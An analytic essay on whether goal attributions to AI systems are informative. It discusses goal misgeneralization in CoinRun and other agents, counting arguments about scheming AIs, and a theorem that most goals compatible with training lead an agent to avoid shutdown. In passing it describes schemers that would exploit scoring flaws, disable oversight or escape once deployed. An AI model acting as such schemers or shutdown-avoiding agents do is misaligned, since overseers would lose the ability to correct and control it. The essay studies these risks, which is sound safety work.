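# Does predicting new behavior make goal attributions informative, or only move the problem into a prior?

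## The predictive criterion and the objection to it

A goal attribution is a claim that a system acts to bring about some outcome, used to predict what the system will do. People make such claims about one another, and about cats, companies and thermostats. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have built theories on such claims. AI safety researchers rely on them because much of what they fear from advanced systems follows from the goals they expect those systems to have. But there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to systems that act on their own, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes at the outset.

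Any behavior maximizes some utility function, meaning some scoring of outcomes. If that is enough for having a goal, then a rock has a goal, and saying that a trained system has one rules out no behavior. A common remedy is the predictive criterion, which counts a goal attribution as informative only if it correctly predicts what the system does in new situations. Critics object that past behavior alone doesn't yield such predictions. The observer has to add assumptions about how the system will generalize from observed cases to new ones, and the critics argue that the goal then only summarizes those assumptions.

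### Why any behavior maximizes something

A system's policy is the rule, known or unknown, that gives its action for every input. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from the history so far (the system's past actions and observations) to a probability distribution over its next action. A policy therefore specifies what the system would do after every possible history, including those that never happen.

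A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better. An agent maximizes expected utility if it always picks the action whose possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, have the highest average score. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, mostly use a close relative called a reward function, which pays out a number at every step. Now take any policy whatever and score it like this:

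U(history, action) = 1 if the policy takes that action after that history, and 0 otherwise.

The policy collects 1 at every step, and nothing can collect more than 1 at a step, so the policy is optimal.

There is a small problem if a run can end early, since a system might then give up a point now to keep the run going and collect more later. The version that Joar Skalse and colleagues prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) avoids this. They give a reward of 0 for any action the policy might take and −1 for any other, so no run can total more than 0 and the policy always gets 0. If the policy never randomizes, it is also the only optimal one. If it does randomize, the function treats all the actions it might take alike, so a system that turns left nine times in ten scores the same as one that turns left half the time.

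AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* credits the observation to others before Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher who used it in 2018 to argue that a system can maximize expected utility without pursuing goals in any worrying sense. The stock example is a creature or robot that only twitches. It perfectly maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to whatever its twitches actually bring about and 0 to everything else. But an observer has to know the twitches before writing that function down, so the function doesn't help predict them. Ronny Fernandez's reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), compares such an explanation to explaining a misfortune by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

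The trick can legitimately be used to prove that a suitable reward function exists. Leike and colleagues imagine rewarding an agent only if its history contains none of the safety failures on a list. The proof works if at least one such history exists, but it doesn't show whether anyone could learn the function from a realistic amount of data.

### Shah's remedy

Shah's own account of what goals are for, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), compares two TicTacToe players. One uses the board and the rules to run minimax, a search that assumes the opponent will always reply as well as possible and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move in a table that lists one for every position. If the table listed the moves minimax would choose, the two would play identically, so no number of games would distinguish them.

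If three in a row now loses the game, the minimax player, given the new rules, still plays optimally. The table keeps completing rows and, as Shah puts it, loses to "any opponent with half a brain".

Shah draws a general idea from this, that a system is goal-directed if an observer can predict its behavior in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. The fear that an AI system will resist shutdown relies on this kind of prediction. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" is a prediction about what the system will do when a human reaches for the off switch, a circumstance it may never have met. MacDermott and colleagues later turned the same idea into a formal definition, which Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) quote and criticize in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Under this definition, a decision is directed toward a utility function to the extent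 that an observer can predict the decision by assuming it optimizes that function. A mouse that heads steadily for the cheese scores high, and one that wanders at random gets the lowest score.

The TicTacToe example makes the criterion look slightly better than it is. Consider a third player that runs minimax but has the old win condition built in. If one square of the board is blocked off, this player still finds the best line of play, while the table has no entry for that position. But in the reversed game it tries to get three in a row and loses, just as the table does. Losing under reversed rules is therefore evidence against one particular goal (winning, however the rules define it) but doesn't rule out others. Which new situation is a fair test depends on which goals the observer already considers plausible.

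Arghal and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, which had to move through small grid mazes to a goal square. In one set-up, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did successfully every time. A system that aims only at the square and a system that also aims at keys would act the same way there. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which no longer had any use. The model still reached the square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. On grids with two equally short paths, one of which had a key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The goal "reach the square" predicts the model's behavior well, but "reach the square, with some pull toward keys" predicts it better, which the runs with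 the door could not have shown.

Shah had a reservation about the criterion, and much of the later dispute depends on it. The goal of acting according to the lookup table also predicts the table's behavior perfectly. Shah wanted "human well-being" to count as a goal, but not "the particular policy x" or "pick actions that start with the letter A", and admitted to not knowing how to draw the line in theory. The closest the essay comes to giving a reason is that following a given policy is a weird, complicated goal.

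Without the line, the criterion excludes nothing, because every system follows some policy x, and the goal "follow policy x" predicts what the system does in every new circumstance. Adding the line requires a judgment, made beforehand, about which goals are admissible, so the criterion relies partly on that judgment where it was supposed to rely on predictions.

### The objection, step by step

Underdetermination means that the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well. A prior is the weight an observer gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence.

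1. An observer has seen a system act on finitely many inputs. Many policies agree on all of those inputs and disagree elsewhere. (Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle in philosophy and the no-free-lunch theorems in learning theory are versions of this point.)
2. Each of those policies maximizes some utility function, by the construction above.
3. So for any action the system could take in a new situation, some goal fits everything the observer has seen and predicts that action.
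4. To call one action likelier than another, the observer must rank the goals that fit.
5. The record cannot supply the ranking, since all these goals fit it equally well. The ranking is therefore a prior, and because each goal here stands for one way of continuing the record, it is a prior over generalizations.

Some arithmetic makes the last step concrete. For an observer who reasons by Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal g after a record D obeys

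P(g | D) ∝ P(D | g) × P(g).

When the record is equally probable under every goal, the middle term cancels and each goal keeps its prior probability. For example, an observer of a TicTacToe player might consider only the three players described above: one that plays to win under whatever rules are in force (prior 0.6), one that always tries for three in a row (0.3), and the table (0.1). The probability that the player will avoid three in a row in a reversed game is 0.6 before the observer has watched any standard games and still 0.6 after ten thousand. One reversed game would move it to nearly 1 or nearly 0. Even this test works only because the observer left out other candidates, such as a player that plays perfectly under the standard and reversed rules but moves at random under any others.

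The rival goals can also be ordinary ones. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how anyone could tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants this particular piece, or one that wants to claim the cheese now and eat it later. Adding a condition to a goal often produces a new goal that fits the behavior already observed just as well.

AI safety provides an example. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to a December 2025 post on how training shapes the motivations of AI systems, describes several kinds of AI that training might produce. A fitness-seeker aims at reward, or at keeping its influence after training, for its own sake. A schemer wants that influence as a means to some long-term end. A kludge has a bundle of narrower aims that happened to be rewarded in training. All of them behave the same way during training, including exploiting flaws in the scoring when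 they can. After deployment, the schemer may try to disable oversight, while the kludge is unlikely to pursue strategies far from anything it met in training. The post's author sees this difference as the reason to care about motivations at all. A critic can reply that the training record fits every candidate, so anyone who predicts the schemer's behavior has already decided how probable schemers are.

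The post does, however, base its weights on an account of which motivations the training process tends to select. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning process settle on one generalization among the many that fit its data. It is a property of the process, whereas a prior belongs to an observer. Two observers can hold very different priors about a network without affecting how it generalizes. The five steps establish that an observer needs a prior, but they leave open whether the facts about training favor one prior over another.

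To avoid step 4 by running more experiments instead of ranking goals, an observer would still need strong assumptions. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that behavioral experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and that the experimenter observes everything and can design environments at will. Such assumptions rule out most of the rival policies before the first experiment, as a prior would. Assuming competence alone is not enough. Bellot, Richens and Everitt, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), find that past behavior only partially determines what even a competent, optimal system will do in new environments.

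### Three claims in one objection

So the steps look sound. What people conclude from them is another matter, and they tend to draw several different conclusions at once.

The relocation claim is that the predictive criterion *only* moves underdetermination into the choice of a prior. It follows from the five steps that the observer needs some prior, but the claim also holds that the problem is as bad there as it was before. That would be true if observers had only taste or convenience to guide them when they weight one goal above another. If something outside the record, such as evidence about how similar training runs have generalized, gave them a reason, the claim would be false, because the criterion would have replaced a hopeless question with one that people can investigate.

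A policy model is an observer's model that predicts a system's actions without mentioning goals, and the redundancy claim is that a goal adds nothing to a good policy model. Shah's essay offers some support for this claim, since people who learn how a system works often stop talking about its goals and make better predictions as a result. For example, anyone who knows that OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, learned by playing against itself can guess that it will cope badly with tricks that never came up in self-play. Knowing that it is trying to win would not have suggested that. A commenter on Fernandez's reply goes further, arguing that checking whether a goal gives the best model of a system requires working out the system's behavior, and that anyone who has done so can answer directly whether the system will deceive people.

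The redundancy claim is true if a policy model can match every prediction that comes from the goal without more data or effort. It fails if knowing the goal lets people predict behavior sooner, with less effort, or in less familiar cases. Given a complete copy of the policy, the goal would add no information about behavior, but nobody has such a copy for a large AI system.

The no-content claim is that predictions about situations that never arise give a goal attribution no content. Suppose someone scraps the TicTacToe player before anybody thinks of reversing the rules. If a statement gets its content only from situations that occur, the claim is true, and "it plays to win, whatever the rules" told people nothing about the player beyond the moves it made. But the claim is false if the player's construction had by then settled how it would have played under reversed rules.

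These claims can come apart. Consider an observer who has the player's complete policy, with its move for every board under every possible set of rules. This observer needs no prior over generalizations, because nothing remains to generalize to, so the relocation claim has no purchase. The goal adds nothing to the forecasts all the same, and the redundancy claim holds. (The goal itself may still be open, since different pairings of a reward function with a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into a policy, can produce the same policy.)

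Suppose an observer has a policy model fitted to standard games and an unsupported hunch that the player plays to win. The relocation claim describes this observer exactly. But the goal attribution is not redundant, because the policy model does not predict what happens in the reversed game, while the goal predicts how the player will fare there if the hunch is right.

The no-content claim is independent of the other two because it concerns whether there is a fact to be right about, while they concern how an observer could learn that fact or use it. There may be a fact about how the scrapped player would have handled reversed rules even if no record of its games could have revealed it. Someone who denies that there is such a fact can still grant that "it plays to win" predicted the player well in every game it played, thanks to a well-founded prior and with fewer resources than any policy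 model would need.

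## Why observed behavior alone cannot fix a prediction

The best-known version of the objection's first step is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. A thing is grue if it is observed before some future time t and is green, or is not observed before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well, but they imply different colors for an emerald first dug up after t.

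The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to reject the word, because which words need a time in their definitions depends on which words people start with. Suppose people grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where a thing is bleen if it is blue and someone observes it before t, or if it is green and nobody observes it before t. They would have to define "green" as "grue if someone observes it before t, and bleen otherwise".

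Goals allow the same construction. "The player tries to win" and "the player tries to win until the end of 2030 and tries to lose after that" both fit every game so far. If a goal A fits a record, then "pursues A until some later time t, then B" fits it too, almost whatever B is. The switch can also be a change in anything that has stayed the same throughout the record, such as the position of an object or the presence of a supervisor.

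Some of these goals would affect behavior early. A mouse that plans ahead and wants cheese until noon and water afterward should start moving toward the water shortly before noon. An observer who sees no such movement can rule out that goal. But an agent that cares only about the present moment or the present game would not prepare for the switch, so a switching goal of that kind fits the record as well as plain A does.

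People sometimes seriously expect a system's goal to produce different behavior after some point, whereas nobody expects that kind of change in emeralds at t. The hypothesis that a system is a schemer, described earlier as cooperating until it has a chance to disable oversight, is grue-like. Researchers worry about it because a system that can tell which situation it is in could behave that way. So an observer can't reject on principle every goal that includes such a switch.

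### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s state the puzzle mathematically for learning algorithms, which are rules that turn data into predictions. If every input has one of two correct answers, and every possible assignment of answers to inputs is equally likely, then every learning algorithm has an expected error rate of one half on inputs outside its data. David Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, stresses the restriction to inputs outside the data, since an algorithm can do well on old inputs just by memorizing them.

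A small case shows why. A system faces eleven situations and goes left or right in each. If it never randomizes, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible policies. An observer watches ten of the situations and sees the system go left every time. Only two policies still fit, one that goes left in the eleventh situation and one that goes right. If the observer started by giving each policy the same weight, then

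P(left | ten lefts) = (1/2048) / (1/2048 + 1/2048) = 1/2.

The prediction would also be 50% after ten rights, or after any mixture of lefts and rights. A longer record doesn't help, because even after a million lefts, one remaining policy goes left next and one goes right. Switching from policies to goals doesn't help either, since equal weights on 2,048 reward functions, one for each policy, still give 50%.

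An observer with a different prior would make a different prediction from the same ten choices. Suppose this observer thinks the system has a fixed probability of going left, and considers every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. After seeing ten lefts in a row, the observer should give an eleventh left a probability of 11/12, or about 92%. A third observer, who expects long runs to end, could just as consistently put it below 50%.

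How much this proves is disputed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that the uniform prior amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, in which case it is unsurprising that all algorithms are equally good. George Boole had noticed the effect in 1854: if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, whatever the others are, then the balls already drawn give no information about the rest. Wolpert answers that the theorems don't assume the uniform prior is true. If algorithm A beats algorithm B under some priors, B does correspondingly better under the others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this answer repeats the problem, since it now counts all priors equally.

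Even without a uniform prior, any algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This is enough to support the objection to the predictive criterion, but it does not show that all predictions are equally good. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a lot of simple structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit this structure.

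### CoinRun

The emerald problem also arises in machine learning. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

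The behavior that fit "go right" also fit other goals, such as "go to the wall". To separate them, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. Yet the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The same training had therefore produced different generalizations in the agent's behavior and in its critic.

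In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) later measured how much of the coin-collecting was accidental. Their standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, while a policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also saw the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

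Langosco and colleagues found that generalization improved greatly when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. That training also fits the goal "get the coin if it is in the last fifth of the level, and otherwise run right". The agents did not learn this spatial version of grue, although no training level counted against it, so something about the learning process must have favored the plainer goal.

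Later work suggests that a little variety is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained agents in three grid worlds and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and a proxy required different behavior. In two of the worlds, standard training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough.

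They also prove that levels that separate the goals may not help if they are rare in training. If the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in a level that separates the goals, and nothing in the others. Its average loss is therefore at most α, the share of training levels that separate the goals. Training never finds a perfect policy. If it stops somewhere within ε of the best possible score, it can stop at an agent that pursues the proxy whenever α ≤ ε.

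*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general lemma. It concerns training environments that are ambiguous between two goals, meaning that exactly the same policies are optimal for both goals under every condition available in training. Suppose the goals diverge badly under other conditions, and the training method may produce any agent that is optimal throughout training. Then the method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal under those other conditions, because an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere is also optimal throughout training.

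One of their examples is a system that learns to judge whether code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. Even if every label is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit the training equally well. The two goals lead to different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot. An observer who knew every reward the system ever received could not tell which goal it had learned.

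The lemma relies heavily on the assumption that training may produce *any* agent that fits. Such a training method would have no useful inductive bias, but the CoinRun agents suggest that real methods have one. The lemma therefore shows that the wrong goal is possible, but not how likely it is.

### Is physics any better off?

An obvious reply is that every prediction from past observations has this problem. Astronomical records fit both "gravity weakens with the square of distance" and "gravity weakens with the square of distance until next Tuesday". If goals need a prior only in the way that physics does, the objection would imply that physics is empty too, which nobody concludes.

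The reply is right that needing a prior is no special defect. David Hume argued that induction rests on the assumption that nature is uniform, which people could justify only by induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss philosophers who think Hume wrongly inferred, from the fact that every inductive inference needs some assumption, that they all need the same one. On this view, people can examine the assumption behind a particular inference. Doing so takes further assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't claim that the regress ever ends, but they think it resembles real inquiry. An observer of CoinRun could examine assumptions in the same way, without a theory of why induction works.

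Still, physicists can find out that they are wrong. Friedl and colleagues recount how astronomers inferred an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle used a telescope to find Neptune about one degree from its calculated position. The astronomers had added a planet to rescue their theory, much as people add conditions to a goal, but anyone with a good enough telescope could check whether the planet was there.

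Evidence can also correct a prior about goals, if the observer sees a situation where the goals predict different behavior. Suppose an observer of CoinRun is 95% sure that the agent's goal is to get the coin and gives "go right" the other 5%. When the coin is moved, a coin-seeker would miss it in 1% of levels, while an agent that just goes right would miss it in 44.5%, like the crude policy that Armstrong and colleagues tested. One missed coin raises the probability of "go right" from 5% to about 70%, and a second raises it to about 99%. After that, the observer's mistaken prior hardly matters. But the observer would never correct it if the coin never moved, or if the prior gave "go right" zero probability.

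Armstrong and colleagues got a machine to do something similar. Their algorithm looked at unrewarded footage from 50 of the new levels and produced two candidate reward functions, which amounted to "get the coin" and "go right". A human chose between them, supplying one bit of information. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. One bit was enough only because the algorithm had already narrowed all the reward functions that fit the original training down to two.

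The comparison with physics is weakest where nobody can produce the situation that would decide between rival goal attributions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a training method in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent's reward falls furthest below what it could have obtained. If the agent ignores the cheese in a maze, the adversary favors mazes where ignoring it loses reward. This made agents much more robust, but the adversary could not favor levels it never encountered and had no way to create. For an advanced AI system, the deciding situation might be a real opportunity to escape human control, which nobody wants to stage, and the system might recognize a fake one. Physics also has inaccessible places, such as the inside of a black hole, so the difference is one of degree, but it can be large.

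Physicists can also pool evidence from many electrons, because one electron behaves like another, but trained agents may differ. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents and then made them choose between an object with the right color and one with the right shape. Changing only the random seed used in training could change which object an agent preferred, so evidence about one agent's goal is only weak evidence about the goal of another agent trained with a different seed.

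No behavior could refute the claim that an agent maximizes some reward function, for the reasons given earlier, but behavior can count against a claim that restricts the possible goals. Langosco and colleagues tested such a claim in a small grid world, where the only goals they allowed were of the form "reach this square". They compared how well those goals explained an agent's path with how well goalless policies did. Under this comparison, an agent that reliably headed for the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while one that had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere had a probability of under 7%. They concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define outside such toy cases.

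Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide a larger test. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colors and shapes in small mazes that each contained one object. Then they put the agents in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs from a set of 24, including some with colors or shapes absent from training. They hypothesized that each agent's choices come from 24 scores, one per object, and that the difference between two objects' scores determines the odds of choosing one over the other. The hypothesis would fail for an agent that preferred a cross to a ring, a ring to a diamond and a diamond to a cross, and nothing in the training ruled that out. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

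About one pair in ten still came out wrong, and all the tests used the same kind of maze. But the hypothesis made predictions that could have failed, and most of them held, which is what people ask of a theory in physics. The reply from physics therefore works for goals like these, where the class is narrow and someone can run the test, but it doesn't support the claim that a system has some goal or other.

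### Simplicity without a prior

Perhaps observers could just prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. Usually that preference is itself a prior, but the philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, defends a version that isn't. It relies on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike about models with adjustable parameters, the numbers that a researcher tunes to fit the data. Under fairly general assumptions, an unbiased estimate of how accurately a model M will predict new data is

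log P(data | L(M)) − k.

L(M) is the model with its parameters set to the values that make the old data most probable, and k is the number of parameters. A model with more parameters always fits the old data at least as well, but part of the improvement comes from fitting accidents that won't recur, and subtracting k corrects for that. The formula contains no prior probabilities for the models, and it can favor a model known to be false if that model is likely to predict well.

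Sober applies this to the motives of chimpanzees. In an imaginary experiment, a chimp can deliver food to itself and a neighbor, to itself only, to the neighbor only, or to neither, all with equal effort. It chooses these options 49%, 46%, 3% and 2% of the time. A purely selfish model has one parameter, for how much the chimp's own food matters. More complicated models add one for the neighbor's food, and perhaps another for an interaction between the two, and fit slightly better. With a few hundred meals, the improvement is too small to justify the extra parameters, and the selfish model scores highest. With two thousand meals at the same frequencies, a model with some concern for the neighbor scores higher.

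So Akaike's method can compare goals, and the data determine how much complexity is justified. Sober contrasts this with declaring that simpler minds have higher prior probability, which he says has the advantages of "theft over honest toil", a phrase he borrows from Bertrand Russell. He argues similarly for attributing to chimps beliefs about what other chimps have seen, since one such belief can replace several separate parameters.

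The estimate concerns new data from the same source as the old, such as more meals in the same cages, but people mostly invoke goals to predict what happens when the source changes. For example, one model of the CoinRun agent might be "heads for the coin, with some chance of failing", and another "heads for the right-hand end, with some chance of failing". Each has one parameter, the chance of failing. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, the two models fit equally well and get exactly the same score, however many levels the observer records. The equal scores are correct, because the models would predict further levels of that kind equally well.

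A goal that switches at a fixed date scores no worse than one that never switches. "Heads for the coin until the end of 2030, then for the right-hand end" also has one parameter, because the date is set in advance. If the observer makes the date adjustable, every date after the end of the record fits equally well, and Sober notes that the method can't score a model whose parameters have no unique best values. A model that allows any reward function has the same problem, so the observer has to narrow the candidates before using the method.

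Other results in learning theory have a similar limit. They can guarantee that an algorithm does nearly as well as the best hypothesis in some class, but *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) points out that for any class there are situations in which even the best hypothesis does badly.

An observer could include some levels with moved coins in the data. "Heads for the coin" and "heads for the right-hand end" would then fit differently, and Akaike's formula would give the better-fitting model a better score. But both models have one parameter and so receive the same penalty for complexity, which means the difference in score would come entirely from the levels with moved coins.

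## Whether the needed prior can be learned from how training generalizes

An observer who cannot test a system in a situation that would distinguish between its possible goals may still know how it was trained and what similar training has produced. Nobody had strong grounds for expecting the first CoinRun agent to run past a moved coin, but its behavior gives anyone training a similar agent today strong grounds to expect the same, even before the new agent has played a level. This expectation is still a prior about the new agent, but it is based on evidence from earlier agents rather than on taste.

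This suggests a way to answer the relocation claim. Fix a training method and a set of training data, and imagine repeating the training many times with different random seeds. Let b(g) be the share of runs that produce a system which behaves in new situations as the goal g would predict. This share is one way to express the inductive bias of the training as a number. It has a value whether or not anyone has measured it. An observer who knew b, and knew nothing else that set this run apart, should simply adopt it:

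P(g | data, training method) = b(g).

If 93 runs in 100 produce agents that go right, then 93% is the sensible probability that the next agent will go right. Using a share of runs also accounts for agents trained with different seeds, which can end up with different preferences. The observer still has a prior, but it is now an estimate of a frequency, which may be wrong but can be corrected with more runs. The predictive criterion would then have moved underdetermination to a place where people can reduce it, contrary to the relocation claim.

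The argument depends on how well people know b. They can measure b for small agents, but have mostly had to guess it for the systems that worry AI safety researchers. Counting arguments are one popular way to guess.

### Counting goals

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses the best-known counting argument. Almost any long-term goal gives a system that understands its situation a reason to score well in training, because scoring well lets it survive to pursue the goal later. A system that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as wanting reward or wanting what its developers want. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the systems that score well, so, other things equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and puts more weight on a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with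 a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument. A network that generalizes has to compute something fairly specific on inputs outside its training data, while one that memorizes can do anything on those inputs. There are more ways to memorize than to generalize, so by this reasoning training should produce memorizers.

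One example is a network trained on 992 problems in adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,100,828 functions assign one of these sums to each pair. About 10^430,096,561 of them get all 992 training problems right. The network learned to add even though the share of these functions that also get at least half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute.

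Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope describe, deliberately produced such networks by rewarding a network for failing on a separate set of examples. These networks were nearly perfect on their training data but scored below 53% on a two-way test where guessing gets 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on the same test, although many of the bad solutions were close by in the space of possible weights. So training does not pick evenly among the functions that fit the data, and a count that assumes it does will be misleading.

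That seems right, but the result covers only generalization to test problems from the same source as the training problems. The CoinRun agent also generalizes very well in that sense, since it succeeds on new levels as long as the coin is at the end. A schemer would pass such a test too. Evidence that training doesn't produce memorizers is therefore weak evidence about which goal it produces, among goals that predict equally good performance on familiar kinds of problem.

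Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has defended a counting argument of this sort, objects that Belrose and Pope count functions rather than the programs, or settings of a network's weights, that compute them. Many programs can compute the same function, and simple functions have far more of them. For example, if a simple rule needs only 10 bits of a 100-bit program, the other 90 can be anything, so 2^90 programs compute it. If each memorizing function needs 60 bits, only 2^40 programs compute any one of them. Even if there are 2^40 such functions (about a trillion), together they have 2^80 programs, about a thousandth as many as the simple rule has.

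Counting programs therefore predicts generalization, and the parallel argument no longer refutes it. But counting programs also changes the case for schemers. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, one defender of counting points out that counting and simplicity become the same consideration here. Each schemer's goal may take many bits to write down, but since any long-term goal will do, the number of possible goals makes up for those bits. Suppose the intended goal takes h bits, and the machinery for working out that good scores serve one's real goal takes s bits. Schemers then outweigh systems with the intended goal by a factor of 2^(h − s). If h is 50 and s is 40, the odds are about a thousand to one in favor of schemers, and swapping the numbers reverses the odds. Nobody knows either number for a real network, and both depend on the choice of programming language.

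It is unclear even whether the cost of the extra thinking outweighs the saving from a simpler goal. Carlsmith suspects that it does. Defenders of counting answer that a very capable system would have the machinery for strategic thinking anyway, which would make s small. Another commenter asked what the counting still contributes once every possibility has a weight. For example, if a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but one can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

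Carlsmith's own reply to Belrose and Pope is about what to believe before such evidence arrives. In his example, Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Now suppose Bob also spent a day on leisure in a city with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and went golfing. Going by the number of venues, we would have expected him to see a film, but our mistake hardly shows that he avoids Chinese food. In the same way, finding out that training avoids memorizers does not show that it avoids schemers, unless training favors a property that schemers lack. Carlsmith asks what that property is. Schemers may have it if it is simplicity, and if it is consistent behavior, a schemer could be said to pursue the same goal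 throughout.

The restaurant example depends on a natural unit to count, and goals don't have one. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord at right angles to it, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats all its options equally, so "random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how the chord is chosen.

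A critic in the comments replied that this only moves the problem up a level, because friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of choosing. The post's author answered that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave an example from biology. Very few of the possible genomes that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse would produce legs, yet natural selection produced many clever animals with legs. To predict whether a clever animal will have legs, one should study natural selection, because counting possible genomes is almost no help.

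The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Carlsmith would give up the hazy count if there were good evidence about which systems training favors, and he thinks looking for that evidence is more useful than arguing about counting. Belrose and Pope claim to have some. They note that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. On such grounds they put the probability that schemers arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That seems far too confident, because language models already respond sharply to small changes in wording when the change matters, and a sign that nobody is watching could matter a great deal to a schemer. Still, their estimate is a claim about b, and experiments could count against it.

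### A theorem about shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) state the count more exactly as a theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. In CoinRun, this set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level. They assume that training picks a goal from this set at random, with every goal equally likely.

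The agent now meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state that it can visit only once. Carrying on leads to other states, some of which the agent can revisit repeatedly. Future rewards count for less than immediate ones, but as long as this discount is mild, a state that the agent revisits is worth V times its reward, where V is greater than 1.

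If shutting down is best under some goal, the one-time reward for shutdown must be at least V times the reward of any state the agent could revisit, and is therefore larger. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one such state gives a new goal under which staying on is better, because the agent can then collect the larger reward repeatedly instead of the smaller one once. Under the theorem's assumptions, none of the states involved occurred in training, so the swap changes nothing there and the new goal is also in the training-compatible set.

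If there are n states the agent could revisit often enough, each goal that favors shutdown has n partners that favor staying on, and no two shutdown-favoring goals share a partner. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% for nine such states.

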